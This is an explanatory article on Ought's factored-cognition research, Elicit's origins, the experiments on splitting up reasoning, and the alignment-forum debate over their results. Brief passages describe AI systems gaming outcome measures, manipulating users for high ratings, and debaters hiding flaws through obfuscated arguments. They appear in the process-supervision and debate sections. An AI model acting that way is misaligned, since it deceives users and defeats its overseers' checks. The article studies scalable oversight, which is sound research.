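# Ought and Elicit: The Debate over AI Capabilities and Factored Cognition

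## What Ought set out to test and how it came to build Elicit

Ought is a nonprofit research organisation that set out to learn how people could get trustworthy help from AI on questions whose answers they cannot easily check. It was founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist who had worked at Stanford. From 2018, Ought's staff ran experiments in which people tried to solve hard problems in small, separate pieces. They later built Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Elicit became an independent company in 2023, and Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do very little after that.

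Training a machine learning system requires a signal that separates good output from bad, and Ought worked on questions where that signal is hard to get. In Go, the rules determine who won, and when a system labels photographs, a person can check the labels. Ought (2019) gave two harder examples, whether to have a particular medical procedure and what risks come with deploying an AI system. Nobody can grade answers to these questions at a glance, and the person asking often lacks the knowledge to grade them at all.

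Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that years of growth figures could eventually show whether an economic policy was good, but that a system would learn very slowly from such feedback. In practice, developers use a measure that is quicker to collect, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard enough on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Paul Christiano, who was also on Ought's board, is an alignment researcher, meaning that he works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

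### Factored cognition, IDA and HCH

Ought's proposed way round the problem was factored cognition, which means doing a complex thinking task by splitting it into small subtasks, each solvable with little knowledge of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, the project's web page, illustrates this with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts and do some light research, but can't answer questions about supersymmetry if they have never heard of it. If this person had 100 assistants, each a fast copy of them with 15 minutes of its own, the total would come to about 25 hours of work. If each assistant had 100 more, it would rise to roughly 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time employment, though no one would have worked for longer than 15 minutes. The open question is what, if anything, would stay out of reach however many layers were added.

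A tree of that size takes far too much work to run for every question. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's training proposal, is meant to provide the benefit without running the whole tree. It starts with a human, H, and an untrained model, X. In the amplification step, H receives a question, splits it into subquestions, puts each to a copy of X, reads the replies and writes an answer. In the distillation step, X trains on the finished questions and answers until it can produce such answers alone. At first X's replies are gibberish and H does everything, so X learns only the answers that H can give unaided. H can then leave the easy pieces to X and answer slightly harder questions, X learns those, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the result is one fast model that approximates a very large team of copies of H.

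Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. One involved a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and the question was where an item $x$ ends up after many shuffles. The split uses the identity

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

One can find the result of $2k$ shuffles by asking about $k$ shuffles, then asking about $k$ more starting from that answer. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 sample decompositions per task. However, a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, and Ought's experiments set out to test this.

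HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is what IDA would arrive at with perfect training. In HCH, a human answers a question with help from copies (or imitations) of themselves, who can each consult further copies, and so on. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gives a formal version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers questions with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) moves it towards a fixed point, where M = Amp(M), and that fixed point is HCH. Reaching it exactly would take infinite data, model size and training time. HCH is appealing for safety because the tree of consultations contains only humans, which gives whoever sets it up some hope of controlling what it aims at, though critics doubt this.

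IDA's safety properties matter little unless the resulting system also performs well. A model that imitates HCH will tend to inherit its weaknesses. If trees of people working in short bursts turn out much weaker than one mind working at length, a company that wants the best available system will train it some other way, and IDA's safety properties won't apply to it. IDA therefore depends on the factored cognition hypothesis being true, meaning that splitting up tasks works for a wide enough range of them to compete with undivided thinking. Hubinger gives insight as an example of how the hypothesis could fail, since hard problems may require intuitive flashes that no tree of people can reproduce.

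Christiano and colleagues seemed to make a weaker claim. They argued that teamwork among copies of a model X need not be efficient and only has to help, because if ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. This is right about a single round of training, but it doesn't settle how capable the model will be after many rounds. The stronger claim is still needed, because the gain has to recur at each new level of ability and the final model has to compete with models that developers trained by other means.

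Stuhlmüller gave the strong version in a 2018 talk that Ought published. He asked whether many short contributions can match what one person achieves over time on essentially all important tasks, and whether large enough trees of question-answerers can then beat other systematic methods. He also named cases he expected to be hard. One was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would have built up concepts and intuitions by working through many simpler problems, but a participant with 15 minutes has none of that background. In principle a tree of question-answerers can run any algorithm, but it is uncertain whether people who each work for 15 minutes can come up with the right one.

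### One question, taken apart

In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought staff showed how they would split a question that researchers often need to answer, "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment.

The question divides into one about the participants and one about the researchers. The question about participants divides again into whether the study had a placebo and whether people knew they were in the placebo group. To answer the placebo question, a model first finds the paragraphs related to placebos. A model then takes one of these paragraphs and determines whether it reports a placebo. It would typically return a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. The answers then pass back up the tree to produce a verdict on the whole study. The following month, Ought demonstrated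 language models working through placebo questions this way.

A fairly small model can check one paragraph for one fact, and a person can verify its answer in seconds. If the final verdict is wrong, someone can trace the error to the step that failed. But correct answers at every step give a correct verdict only if the task was split up soundly. Some double-blind trials compare two active drugs in identical capsules and have no placebo. A system that treated a placebo as essential would misjudge these trials even if it read every paragraph correctly. The example is also easier than the textbook problem, because the relevant facts about a trial usually appear in identifiable places in the text, while the textbook problem has no such paragraph to find.

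### Process and outcome supervision

By 2022 Ought had a second set of terms for much the same idea. Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained them that April in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Byun had come to Ought from the financial technology industry and later became Elicit's co-founder and chief operating officer. Process supervision means checking or training an AI system on the steps of its reasoning, while outcome supervision means training it on how good its final results look or turn out to be. Outcome supervision is usually paired with end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of the system together to improve the final score.

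Designers taking an outcome-based approach to a search engine would tune the whole system to win high ratings from users. With a process-based approach, they would first write down the questions that determine whether a search result is good, such as whether the writer is an expert in the field, and then train a separate component for each question. People already rely on process when they have no track record to go by. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

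Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred training AI on process rather than outcomes for two reasons. Multi-decade forecasts and AI policy offer hardly any outcomes to train on, so they expected AI that depends on outcomes to get better at persuading people and holding their attention while lagging on long-range questions. They also expected capable systems to eventually game any outcome measure they were trained on, by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that was easier than doing the work.

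Process supervision requires steps to supervise, and factored cognition provides them. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the fundamental problem in building a process-based system is reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. Elicit reviewed literature through a series of such tasks, so Ought staff introduced its architecture in the August 2022 session as "an implementation of factored cognition".

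In IDA, the tree exists only during training, and the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route. In Elicit, the steps remain when the product runs, but some of them were calls to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained end to end to predict text. Ought could choose what each call was for and inspect the output, but it could not see the reasoning in between. Stuhlmüller and Byun accepted that neural networks are always partly outcome-based. They also conceded that end-to-end training can almost always win on any one metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. They hoped that if early advanced systems caused trouble, developers would want to switch away from end-to-end training, and that enough practical know-how would exist by then to make switching realistic.

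### From experiments to a company

Stuhlmüller wanted to build tools for reasoning long before the technology could support them. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a Latent Space podcast interview with him and Byun, he said he opened a nonprofit lab to do research in the meantime because academics struggle to hire great engineers and a start-up seemed premature. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $525,000 grant to the new organisation alongside a separate grant from Christiano, and gave its trust in Christiano's judgement as one reason. Ought planned to begin with concepts and prototypes and to focus more on applications over time.

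No language model could do the work in 2018 and 2019, so Ought had people stand in for them. In one set-up, a participant who could read only a little of a text had to evaluate the work of another who had read all of it. Ought also ran the programming relay and the movie-review experiments in this period.

In July 2019 Christiano, by then a donor as well as a board member, made a public case for supporting Ought. Its largest project at the time was factored evaluation, which means judging an argument by showing each judge one step and combining their verdicts. An honest expert and a malicious one propose competing answers, and the judge has to pick the better one by asking subquestions, which the same two experts also answer. Christiano thought human experts were a useful analogy for powerful AI, because a model trained on a measurable objective behaves, at best, like an expert with an incentive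 to maximise it. He wanted the scheme to work well among people before any model was strong enough to take part, and he expected to revise it substantially or even reject it.

He also argued that even if factored evaluation never became critical for alignment, it would probably improve AI that helps humanity with long-term challenges, relative to AI that designs new technologies or manipulates people. This is called differential progress, which means speeding up safety-relevant work more than the work that creates the risk. Ought later defended Elicit on similar grounds. Christiano also gave $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought (2020) announced that February.

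On 11 June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could answer questions and do many other language tasks without separate training for each. Byun called for beta testers of Ought's GPT-3 research assistant on 16 December 2020, according to the archive page *Ought* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the later debate took place. At the start of 2021 the team decided to build a product.

They began with literature review, partly because researchers most wanted help there, according to Ought's *Elicit*. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe the resulting tool in an essay for the OECD. When a user asks, for instance, how creatine affects cognition, Elicit searches a database of papers by meaning instead of exact wording, and a model condenses each abstract into a one-sentence answer. Elicit also flags the randomised trials and extracts who took part, what the researchers tested and what they measured.

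In the August 2022 session, someone asked why a nonprofit with a theory to test should build a product at all. Part of the answer was that the team liked building things. The staff also said that choosing the right task for an experiment had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and that when an experiment failed, they often could not tell whether decomposition had failed or whether they should have simplified the task further. With a product in view, they had a better idea of which research would be useful. They admitted that their research and product aims could conflict, since the best fix for a product problem might simply be a bigger model, and one of them guessed that a for-profit would find it harder to make good choices. In April of that year, Ought staff had also told a commenter who was worried about misuse that, as a nonprofit, they had no obligation to make Elicit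 a commercial success.

Little more than a year later, on 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Ought sold Elicit its intellectual property, and most of the staff moved to the new company. A board of three, Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided on the sale. They had no conflicting interests in the new company and took advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuer.

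The board gave two reasons for the sale. A company could raise funding and scale up, which the board thought was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and the equity stake Ought received made the sale financially prudent for Ought. By then, Elicit had raised $9 million from investors. If Elicit returns profits, Ought may resume activities.

Byun played down the change in the podcast interview, saying that the team had already worked like a start-up and that Elicit would make no money if it failed to help people discover the truth. This only partly answers the 2022 worry, because customers will pay for accurate answers but may not care whether the accuracy comes from visible steps or from a larger model.

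This history led to two disputes. The first is over whether the experiments' results count against factored cognition, or whether the experiments were too small and too short to tell. The second is over whether Elicit, a general research tool built by people who feared advanced AI, did more to advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, than to get those systems to do what people intend.

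## What Ought's experiments found

The dispute over factored cognition depends on a few experiments. In the two best known, people each did a piece of the work, while the third, published in 2023, used language models instead.

### The relay game

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper, came up with the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

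Ought (2018) imposed only the time limit and did not tell players to split the problem up, because it wanted to see what strategies they would find themselves. Each new player could read the whole problem, so the relay tested factored cognition less strictly than a tree in which each person sees only one subquestion.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours and solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. Four solutions is a poor result by that standard, but the players averaged only 72 minutes per problem. By Ought's interim count, only 25 problems had received five or more attempts, so the other 15 had received at most 40 minutes of work. Some relays therefore failed after less time than a lone programmer might have needed.

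One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, the player spent the full ten minutes reading up on the problem. The player made the most progress when someone had left a specific task to do. For instance, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, which is what factored cognition requires of a subtask.

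Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often means understanding both the problem and the code. The longest relay, on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players and still failed, probably in part because one wrong line remained in the code to the end. Players solved another puzzle, Prize Strings, in three attempts, with each player quickly building on the last one's work.

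The organisers concluded that, for inexperienced players, relay was probably less efficient than having one person work alone, though they had not run a proper comparison. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved these problems under any conditions, which makes it hard to blame the failures on decomposition. Players also needed several rounds to learn that they should leave the next person in a better position, even if they made less headway themselves. The game therefore shows that strangers do badly at relay without practice, but not how much of the lost efficiency practice would recover.

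### From doing the task to judging it

In the same months, Ought ran a stricter version with volunteers from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Seven to ten people at a time worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They built trees of subquestions, and for most of the sessions each person had about 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished few questions, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

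This overhead was one reason why Ought changed course in March 2019. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), splitting up any task of interesting complexity took extremely large trees. Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up only the judging and lets experts produce answers however they like. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. The change also allowed for machine learning systems trained end to end, as long as people could evaluate their output. It was a real retreat from the original idea, because the expert's own thinking no longer had to be split up.

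The first version was the contest Christiano had described between an honest expert and a malicious one. The judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. A different judge ruled on the experts' replies to each question. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

These trees also grew, and in one extreme case 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought had hoped that players would develop good questioning strategies by trying to win, but most of their strategies suited only this game. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably even for album reviews. Its staff decided to design the strategies themselves, start with very shallow trees, and have several people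 judge each step so that one careless mistake could not decide the outcome.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought reported the resulting experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. The experiment replaced the live questioning with short written arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim, using a few subclaims to support it and short quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the steps of the argument.

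Each judge saw a single step of an argument, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, but not the review itself. The judge then estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that evidence. At least four people judged every step. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Ought combined the judgments by a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step of the argument passes. Two settings determine whether a step passes. The first is which judgment counts, anywhere from the most sceptical to the most generous, and the second is the pass mark.

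At the best settings Ought found, the method gave these results for the full arguments:

| | Method accepted the claim | Method rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was true | 10 | 14 |
| Claim was false | 1 | 24 |

Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims that the method accepted, was 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 0.69. On these figures, the method rarely accepted misleading arguments, but it also rejected most sound ones. Ought cared most about precision, which makes sense for a method meant to supervise experts who are not fully trusted.

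However, Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and they were rather odd. In effect, the lowest judgment on each step decided it, and the pass mark was 23%. An argument received about 32 judgments on average and survived only if almost none of them fell below that mark. At these settings, the method got 34 of 49 arguments right. It got 29 right (an accuracy of 0.59) when Ought used the 25th percentile of the judgments and a pass mark of 50%, and 27 right (0.55) with the median judgment and a pass mark of 75%. Rejecting every claim unread would have got 25 right. The result is suggestive, but it could easily have looked much weaker on a fresh set of arguments.

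Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the arguments did carry information. Ought also tested a shallower version, in which quotes supported the main claim directly, without subclaims. Its accuracy was 0.65 at its own best settings, against 0.69 for the full arguments, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. Some judges of the full arguments also had slightly more text to read. This comparison matters more for the factored cognition hypothesis than the main accuracy figures do, because the hypothesis depends on extra layers of argument helping judges.

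### Where the judges went wrong

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to think claims were true. Some of their mistakes came from careless work by the experts, which better quality control could fix. Others came from the splitting itself. Write $S$ for a false claim, $q$ for a quote and $t$ for the whole review. In many of the arguments that fooled judges,

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

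A quote can make a claim look likely when the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. For example, one claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could tell that they were adults, partly because one of them is a college graduate, but no single 200-character quote showed this.

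Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without ever saying so, in which case no short extract conveys much. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases. They might, since a larger tree has room to discuss context, but the experiment used no more than two layers.

Ought's staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited two-layer arguments, which should have made the method look better. They also adjusted the judges' instructions along the way, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought fully disclosed these flaws. It concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

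### How errors add up

The weakest-link rule becomes harsher as arguments grow. The following arithmetic is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that each step of a sound argument passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. An argument with $n$ steps then passes with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.9,

$$0.9^{4} \approx 0.66 \qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

All the steps pass in about 66% of four-step arguments, but in only about 12% of twenty-step arguments. For a twenty-step argument to match the four-step one, each step would have to pass about 98% of the time.

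The rule has this cost for the same reason that it helps catch false arguments. Judges can reject an argument at any step, and they have more chances to do so when it is longer. Using more judges per step can raise $p$, as can lowering the pass mark, though a lower mark also lets more false arguments through. Splitting a hard step into easy ones should raise $p$ too, and factored cognition depends on $p$ rising fast enough to make up for the larger number of steps. Many steps in Ought's experiment were still hard because judges had to weigh fine points of wording and notice when evidence was missing, so the experiment is little evidence of how reliable people would be on really simple steps.

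### Language models take over the steps

By 2022, language models could do work that Ought had once needed volunteers to do, and Stuhlmüller described Elicit as "the natural continuation" of the experiments with people. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on questions that Elicit's users ask about scientific papers.

Developers began with a simple way of splitting the task and ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers. When an answer was wrong, they searched a record of every model call for the step that had failed. They fixed that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording the instructions, then ran the whole process again.

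The baseline was the method Elicit was using at the time, which had only two steps. A small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, answered from that paragraph. Reppert and colleagues measured accuracy on test questions they had kept apart from development:

| Task | Test items | Elicit's method | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
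| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but some of the tests are small. For example, the rise from 25% to 65% on describing placebos is eight more correct answers out of 20.

It is less clear how much of this was due to decomposition. For the first task, the developers wrote one branch that followed their own reasoning. It listed the groups in the trial, described each and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. A second branch asked the model about every paragraph and pooled the replies. Nearly all the improvement came from the second branch. A few lines of code that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task without a language model,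 but only 10% on describing the placebo.

For the question about sticking to treatment, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model worked examples from experts brought it to 70%. Worked examples make a step more reliable without dividing it, so that part of the gain is not evidence for factoring. Adding a step to prune the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. On the language-processing papers, pruning also lowered accuracy slightly, and the best version again combined better paragraph selection with worked examples. This at least showed that a method built for medical trials could work in another field.

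Reppert and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to helping the model use long texts. Their model could handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including its answer, so a typical paper did not fit. Filling the prompt with as much of the paper as possible scored 69% on spotting placebos and 30% on describing them, about the same as Elicit's method. These results apply to models from 2022. Newer models can read a whole paper at once, so splitting the work would need to offer some other advantage if the study were repeated. Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one call, and they expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" it on performance unless better tools kept it competitive.

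The developers also acknowledged that they "always have access to the correct answer" while improving the steps, an advantage that the theory does not allow for. Factored cognition is supposed to help most with questions whose answers nobody can check. For those questions, developers could not compare the output with the truth to find which step to repair. They would have to judge each step on its merits, as the judges of the film-review arguments did with mixed success.

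### What a test of the hypothesis would need

The factored cognition hypothesis is about how divided work compares with undivided work, so a test needs both. It would give the same people or the same model a hard task whole and in pieces, let them practise, and see whether the gap in performance closes as the tree of subtasks grows. None of the three experiments did this. The relay game had no comparison group of people working alone, the film-review arguments stopped at two layers, and Reppert and colleagues chose the placebo task partly because they expected it to be easy.

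The experiments show that the method sometimes works. Some subtasks can be done on their own, and people who have never seen a text can catch some false claims about it. The experiments do not establish a limit on what practised teams or much deeper trees could do. Still, the hypothesis covers far harder problems than these. A supporter in 2018 might reasonably have hoped for a clear success on one-page film reviews, and the lack of one is at least mild evidence that dividing up thought is difficult.

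The experiments also give some idea of how much work the method takes. Evaluating 49 two-layer arguments about texts that one person can read in a few minutes took 1,552 judgments. That would be less of a problem for IDA than for a product, because IDA needs the tree only during training. But someone still has to find a way of splitting the work that gives good answers, and Ought's participants had not found one for the harder tasks.

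## Do the results count against factored cognition?

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* on the Alignment Forum. He argued that Ought's experiments had failed and that anyone who had worked in a company should have expected them to. He also warned readers that the post was one-sided and uncharitable, and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. The replies were more careful than the post and contain most of the arguments on both sides.

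### Wentworth's case

Wentworth wrote that most people in a bureaucracy are decent and trying to help, but bureaucracies are still incompetent because it is hard to coordinate people and to explain what one part of a job needs from another. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a deal is for asks a lawyer who knows the law to draw up a contract. Wentworth expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract than the two could together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he saw no good general solution.

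He took the relay game as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

In the comments, Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets split up work very well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But aligning AI through factored cognition requires splitting every subproblem that comes up. If people can't split one of them without missing something crucial, that could spoil the whole result.

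His account of the experiment is imprecise in places. He guessed, though he was unsure, that players had five minutes each, while Ought's write-up gives ten. He also recalled hearing about the "then-upcoming" experiment in summer 2019 and asking Christiano what the fallback was for when it failed. The relay game had ended in November 2018, so he may have been thinking of a later experiment, and his recollection doesn't show that he predicted the relay's result. The participant's story matches the write-up on how little the notes helped, except on Prize Strings, where players built on each other's work.

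### Would copies of one person do better than a company?

One commenter objected that companies achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person because they put in a hundred times the hours. Factored cognition needs more, since no one in the tree is allowed to do a large part of the work. That is a fair answer, but it also weakens his use of companies as evidence. Employees spend months or years getting to know a product, and they differ in what they want. Copies of one person who each work for 15 minutes differ from employees in both respects. The record of companies, good or bad, is therefore only indirect evidence about a tree of copies.

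Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, pointed out that economists' models of why firms exist and why markets fail assume that the participants have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears. Wei Dai therefore asked why copies who share all their interests should have the same problems as a company. Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth was more confident than his arguments justified.

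Wentworth answered that people who share a goal can still lack information. In a large project, for example, it is hard to work out which parts caused a success or a failure, a problem known as credit assignment. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then switched to charging one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection, and spent far less time negotiating. They all trusted each other to report honestly, so the price was useful because it let people see how much their actions affected the others. The example supports Wentworth's claim that coordination is hard even among friends, but it also shows that a good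 rule can make it much easier.

He also worried about persuasive errors. Suppose someone far down the tree drops their subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is persuasive, the next person up may pass it on whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people were most inclined to pass on. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. Even Ought's album-review trees were far too small to test it.

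Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful about these schemes, agreed with Wei Dai that copies would have less office politics. He also pointed out that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while the designers of a tree need to work out a procedure only once, because every position runs the same model. They can therefore afford a much more elaborate one. Then there is size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of IDA approximate a tree of about

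$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

agents. Shah thought that a tree this large could use strategies closer to brute-force search, which no human organisation could attempt.

Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but he thought that if so much depended on them, people should already be testing elaborate ones on human volunteers. He credited Ought with doing roughly that. He was not persuaded that greater size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend any scheme by hoping that the trend reverses at some enormous scale. Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if teams of 15-minute workers already do at least slightly better than one such worker.

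By the end, Wentworth and Shah disagreed about less than the post suggested. Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do far better than he would alone, but he didn't think they would end up using very many copies. Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do much better than one, provided they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. The relay game did not test that condition, because its players had little practice.

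### How much a predicted failure counts

Shah had also predicted that the relay game would go badly. Under Wentworth's post, he reproduced a Facebook comment that he said he had written before anyone played. He argued that explaining a problem is hard even between two copies of the same person when only one of them knows the answer. For one Project Euler puzzle about cubes, he predicted a slowdown of more than 50 times, which he put at over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, though the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer, which is almost exactly what Wentworth's participant described.

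Shah kept his view of the hypothesis after the failure, and he was entitled to. Write $H$ for the factored cognition hypothesis and $F$ for a failed experiment. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(\text{not } H \mid F)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment had a 90% chance of failing if the hypothesis was true and a 99% chance if it was false. A failure would then lower the odds of the hypothesis by only about 9%, while a success would have raised them tenfold.

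In an earlier exchange, Shah described Ought's strategy in much the same terms. As he understood it, Ought tried things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would rule out factored cognition. This was why its staff talked about tasks as demanding as the hardest exercise in a textbook. Shah later said his memory of their reasoning was shaky.

His reading fits the relay game better than the film reviews. For the film reviews, Ought deliberately chose an easier task. A supporter should have expected that experiment to have a fair chance of success, so its mixed result is stronger evidence against factored cognition than the relay's failure.

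When an experiment failed, Ought's staff could not tell whether the task or the mechanism was at fault. In the question-and-answer session that same month, they also said that their findings had seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task, and they doubted that the findings would hold up in real use. These doubts are a reason to discount the successes as well as the failures, so the experiments confirm Wentworth's view less than he claimed.

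### Knowledge that has to be in one head

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised an objection that does not depend on office politics or lack of practice. He had worked in engineering teams of about ten people, and he agreed that such a team can design a better and more complex device than any one member could. But the members had to keep explaining things until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. Replacing them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. In his last job, Byrnes often worked on algorithms, laser specifications and users' requirements all at once, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone assigned only to fix the laser would never have found.

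Byrnes made a related point about how people use rules that are only roughly true. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when there is an exception, such as a file path. Similarly, a colleague in a meeting can speak up when someone proposes an idea that failed last week. In factored cognition, he wrote, you present your report and then leave the meeting, so you aren't there when your knowledge becomes relevant.

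Ought's own data contain a small example of this. The judges who mistook the adult characters in Ebert's review for high-school students lacked a fact that appeared elsewhere in the review, and nobody who knew it could interrupt. A tree can reduce the problem by passing more context to each worker or by letting workers ask questions back, but each addition makes the pieces larger and less independent. At some point the work is no longer factored in the sense the hypothesis requires. Byrnes called himself "cautiously pessimistic" but thought the idea was still worth trying.

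### Flaws that nobody can find

Some of the strongest evidence against factored cognition came from Christiano's own later work on debate, a training scheme related to IDA. In debate, two AI systems defend competing answers and a human judges between them, usually by following one branch of the argument down to a step small enough to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described trials in which people debated physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

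A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a few false steps without knowing where they are. To do this, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the answer follows from it, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, some of the subclaims are very likely false, but neither side knows which. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a long argument that is entirely correct.

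Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it has smaller factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could spot the dishonest argument in this example, because proving that the test works is much easier than factoring. They found no similar clue in the physics debates.

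The honest arguments in those debates were also long. Two had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest debater on a final step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Ought's film-review judges fell far short of that standard, disagreeing widely about much simpler steps.

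Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a long argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold up despite several of them. They believed that many important decisions can't be supported by such an argument, and that this could limit IDA as well as debate. An expert may be right because of concepts learned from long experience, and explaining the reasoning step by step to a layperson may produce an argument too long for even the expert to check. This problem goes further than the one in the relay game, where players had trouble finding a good way to split the work. Even when every step is simple enough for a judge to understand, the judge may be unable to tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

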